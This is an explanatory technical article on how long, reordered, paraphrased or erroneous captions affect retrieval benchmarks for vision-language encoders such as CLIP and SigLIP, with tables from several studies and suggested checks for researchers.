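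If missing details were the main obstacle, longer captions should have closed the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude instead that images and texts organise fine detail differently. Gemini's captions may also have stopped adding new visual facts after a few hundred words, which would partly explain the plateau. The result doesn't carry over directly to Recall@K. Mentioning a red bucket in the last sentence of a long caption hardly changes a table of all pairwise similarities, but it can decide which of two beach pictures ranks first.

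### Captions longer than the text encoder accepts

A text encoder can use the red bucket only if the sentence falls within its limit. CLIP accepts 77 tokens and SigLIP 2 accepts 64. Lavoie and colleagues counted the tokens in the common test sets:

| Test set | Who wrote the captions | Images | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | people | 5,000 | 13.5 |
| Urban1k | GPT-4V | 1,000 | 131.4 |
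| DOCCI | people | 5,000 | 141.5 |
| DCI | people | about 7,800 | 174.2 |

COCO captions fit easily within the length limit of CLIP's text encoder, but the limit cuts off nearly half of an average DOCCI description and more than half of an average DCI one. If the only detail that distinguishes two pictures comes after the cutoff, CLIP can't use it, however clearly the vision encoder has captured it.

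Researchers have tried several ways around the limit. Long-CLIP stretches the part of the text encoder that represents word positions and then trains on long captions. Herbst and colleagues split each long caption into chunks, embedded the chunks separately and averaged the results. In *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens*, Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues expected averaging to work badly for the much longer texts they had collected in DCI. They had the language model Llama 2 summarise the text until it fitted, producing several captions per image with an average of 49 tokens. Summarising avoids cutting off the end of the text, but the summaries sometimes mix up references.

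The texts in DCI are so long because Urbanek and colleagues had workers describe each photograph in parts as well as whole. A segmentation model first outlined regions of the photograph, such as the windows and balconies of a building. Workers then wrote a short caption for the whole image, described each region, starting with the smallest, and finally described the whole scene and how its parts relate. Together these texts average 1,111 words per image. The average of 174 tokens in the table suggests that retrieval tests use only the description of the whole scene, so a DCI score does not measure retrieval with thousand-word captions.

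### Does the opening sentence do most of the work?

Even a caption that fits within the limit may not test an encoder on all the caption's details. Most captions in DOCCI and DCI have 3 to 10 sentences, according to *MulCLIP* (2026). Lavoie and colleagues noticed that the first sentence usually summarises the whole scene, whether a person or a model wrote it. If a text encoder relies mainly on that summary, a long-caption test works much like a short-caption one.

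The order of sentences in a caption affects how well Long-CLIP retrieves images. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of each DOCCI caption lowered text-to-image retrieval by 9.7%, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1%. Some loss from the deletion is expected because it removes information. Swapping sentences removes nothing and leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so the text encoder must be responsible for that drop.

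Encoders with the original, shorter limits have the same weakness. Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption, about 47 tokens, and put copies of "This is a photo." in front. The score fell for all four encoders they tested, two versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP. Just one or two copies caused a large drop for the SigLIP models. Swapping the two sentences also lowered every encoder's score. SigLIP 2's fell the most, by 8.5%.

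The second sentence also helped the SigLIP models, which scored higher with both sentences in the original order than with the first alone. This benefit disappeared when the summary came second. With the sentences in their original order, the encoders that were better at retrieval with short captions were also better on DOCCI, so a good score on long captions may reflect the same abilities that COCO already tests.

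Some of the weakness comes from training, because ShareGPT4V's captions also begin with a summary. Lavoie and colleagues trained DeBias-CLIP on captions without the first sentence. They sampled randomly from the remaining sentences and added empty tokens in front of them to train the later positions too. DeBias-CLIP retrieved better than Long-CLIP with both long and short captions, and it depended less on sentence order.

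Anyone testing a vision encoder with long captions can check for the problem by scoring the same gallery with four versions of the captions: the full text, the first sentence alone, everything except the first sentence, and the full text with its sentences in random order. The difference in score between the original and shuffled captions measures how sensitive the text encoder is to sentence position. If two vision encoders with the same text model tie on the first sentence but one leads on the remaining sentences, that lead is better evidence than the full-caption score that the leading encoder captures finer detail.

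### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

Changes to individual words can also lower a score. Hendriksen and colleagues altered captions in 13 ways and measured how much RSum fell, averaged over four dual encoders. These are some of the results for the original captions:

| Alteration | Fall on COCO | Fall on Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| One letter missing | 13.1 | 7.0 |
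| Nouns replaced by synonyms | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Adjectives replaced by synonyms | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| "true is true" added at the end | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Swapping two letters hurt retrieval more than replacing nouns did, perhaps because a text encoder may split a misspelling like "Lnodon", which a person barely notices, into fragments it has rarely encountered. Synonyms for nouns hurt more than synonyms for adjectives, perhaps because nouns carry more of the content or because their synonyms fit less well. Shuffling all the words caused the largest fall, about 23 on both datasets.

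None of these changes touched an image, so the losses all come from the text. More detailed captions reduced the loss for 10 of the 13 alterations on COCO, but for only 5 on Flickr30k. Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that more detailed captions make retrieval less fragile, since a model can rely on other details when one word is damaged. That conclusion doesn't hold on Flickr30k, where they suggest the original captions were already detailed enough.

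More recent research looks at which images are retrieved and not only at the overall score. Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, gave CLIP different versions of queries such as "A photo of a young female academic" and counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked images two versions shared:

| Change to the query | Images shared |
|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% |
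| "an image of" removed | 79% |
| One attribute replaced by a synonym | 70% or 74% |
| Both attributes replaced | 63% |
| Whole query rewritten by Llama 3.1 | 64% |

Rewriting the whole query replaced more than a third of the top 100 results. The new results aren't necessarily worse, since the collection contains many pictures that fit the same description. The measure records whether the results changed, not whether they were correct. Schlegel and colleagues also note that synonyms don't always mean exactly the same thing.

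They also report a rank correlation below 0.04 over the complete lists of images for every kind of change, which would mean that replacing "image" with "picture" reordered almost everything. This is hard to reconcile with 89% agreement in the top 100 and 93% in the top 1,000. The correlation may have been miscalculated, so the agreement among the top results is safer evidence.

For a benchmark with several human captions per image, *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) proposes a simple measure. Each caption of an image serves as a query in turn, and r₁ to r_K are the ranks at which the image appears. Then

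worst gap = highest rank number − lowest rank number

Suppose an image ranks 1st, 1st, 2nd, 4th and 40th when its five captions are used as search queries. The worst gap, between its best and worst ranks, is 39, although most of the captions retrieve it well. A large gap isn't always the encoder's fault, since the fifth caption might be "a dog outside", which fits dozens of pictures. But if the captions are true paraphrases, the gap should be small. In *Text as Partial Constraint*, a model trained to match what an image's captions have in common had smaller gaps than one trained in CLIP's usual way.

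A stricter test requires success with every wording. Urbanek and colleagues had CLIP match regions of a photograph with summaries of their descriptions, in groups of eight. It was right 40.1% of the time with one summary per region, but only 11.2% with five summaries per region when the worst-scoring one determined success. The second test is also harder because each region has more wrong captions to compete with, but the drop suggests that many of the successes depended on a favourable summary.

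A researcher comparing two vision encoders only needs to check that their order stays the same when the captions are paraphrased, even if the scores change. A language model can write five paraphrases of each test caption, and the researcher can score both encoders on all five versions. If encoder A leads by 2 points on average but loses on two of the versions, the lead is too uncertain to attribute to vision.

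### Mistakes in generated captions

A captioner can paraphrase without changing the meaning, but it can also describe something that isn't in the picture. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) surveys the methods for detecting these errors. The oldest, CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with those that people mentioned or that an object detector found, but it covers only COCO's fixed list of objects. A later method, ALOHa, uses a language model to extract the objects from the caption and matches them by meaning, so it can handle any object.

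Dual encoders can often detect such mistakes too. In the comparison by Sarto and colleagues, a score based on CLIP's similarity distinguished correct captions from versions with a wrong word in 87% to 91% of cases on the FOIL test. This ability is normally useful, but it works against the encoder when the benchmark counts the faulty caption as correct.

Suppose a captioner describes the picture of the dog on the beach as "dog chasing a ball on a beach", although there is no ball. The gallery also contains "dog on a sandy beach", written for another photograph. Two encoders might give these similarities:

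| Caption | Encoder that detects balls | Encoder that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "dog chasing a ball on a beach" (assigned) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| "dog on a sandy beach" | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The more accurate encoder gives the faulty caption a lower similarity and records a miss. The other one records a hit. If a share e of the captions contains such an error, the overall score is

score = (1 − e) × success with correct captions + e × success with faulty captions

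Suppose the accurate encoder succeeds with 80% of correct captions and 40% of faulty ones, while the other encoder succeeds with 78% and 70%. If no captions are faulty, the accurate encoder leads by 2 points. If 10% are faulty, it scores 76% and the other scores 77.2%. In this example, the order reverses once more than about 6% of the captions are faulty.

Captions written by people also contain errors. When two annotators checked 50 original COCO pairs for Weng and colleagues, both rejected 3 of them, though the sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. A captioner built on the encoder under test may share that encoder's errors, as in self-retrieval, while human mistakes are less likely to match them.

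Averaging several captions per image offers some protection against wrong ones. Vo and colleagues replaced a growing share of their added captions with captions of other images, without retuning the weights they had set for correct captions. The added captions did not hurt retrieval until about 60% of them were wrong, when Recall@1 fell below that of the plain encoder by 1.6 points for SigLIP and 4.2 points for OpenCLIP. However, those captions supplemented the image, whereas a test that accepts only one caption as correct has no others to compensate if that caption is faulty.

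Urbanek and colleagues argued that automatic captions were not yet reliable enough to evaluate models, because the ones they examined contained invented details and missed important parts of the photograph. Captioners have improved since then, so that judgment may be too strict for current ones. A researcher can easily check by having people delete invented details from the captions of a few hundred test images, then rerunning the test on those images with the rest of the gallery unchanged. If an encoder gains much more than the others, the invented details had been lowering its score even though it represented the images correctly.
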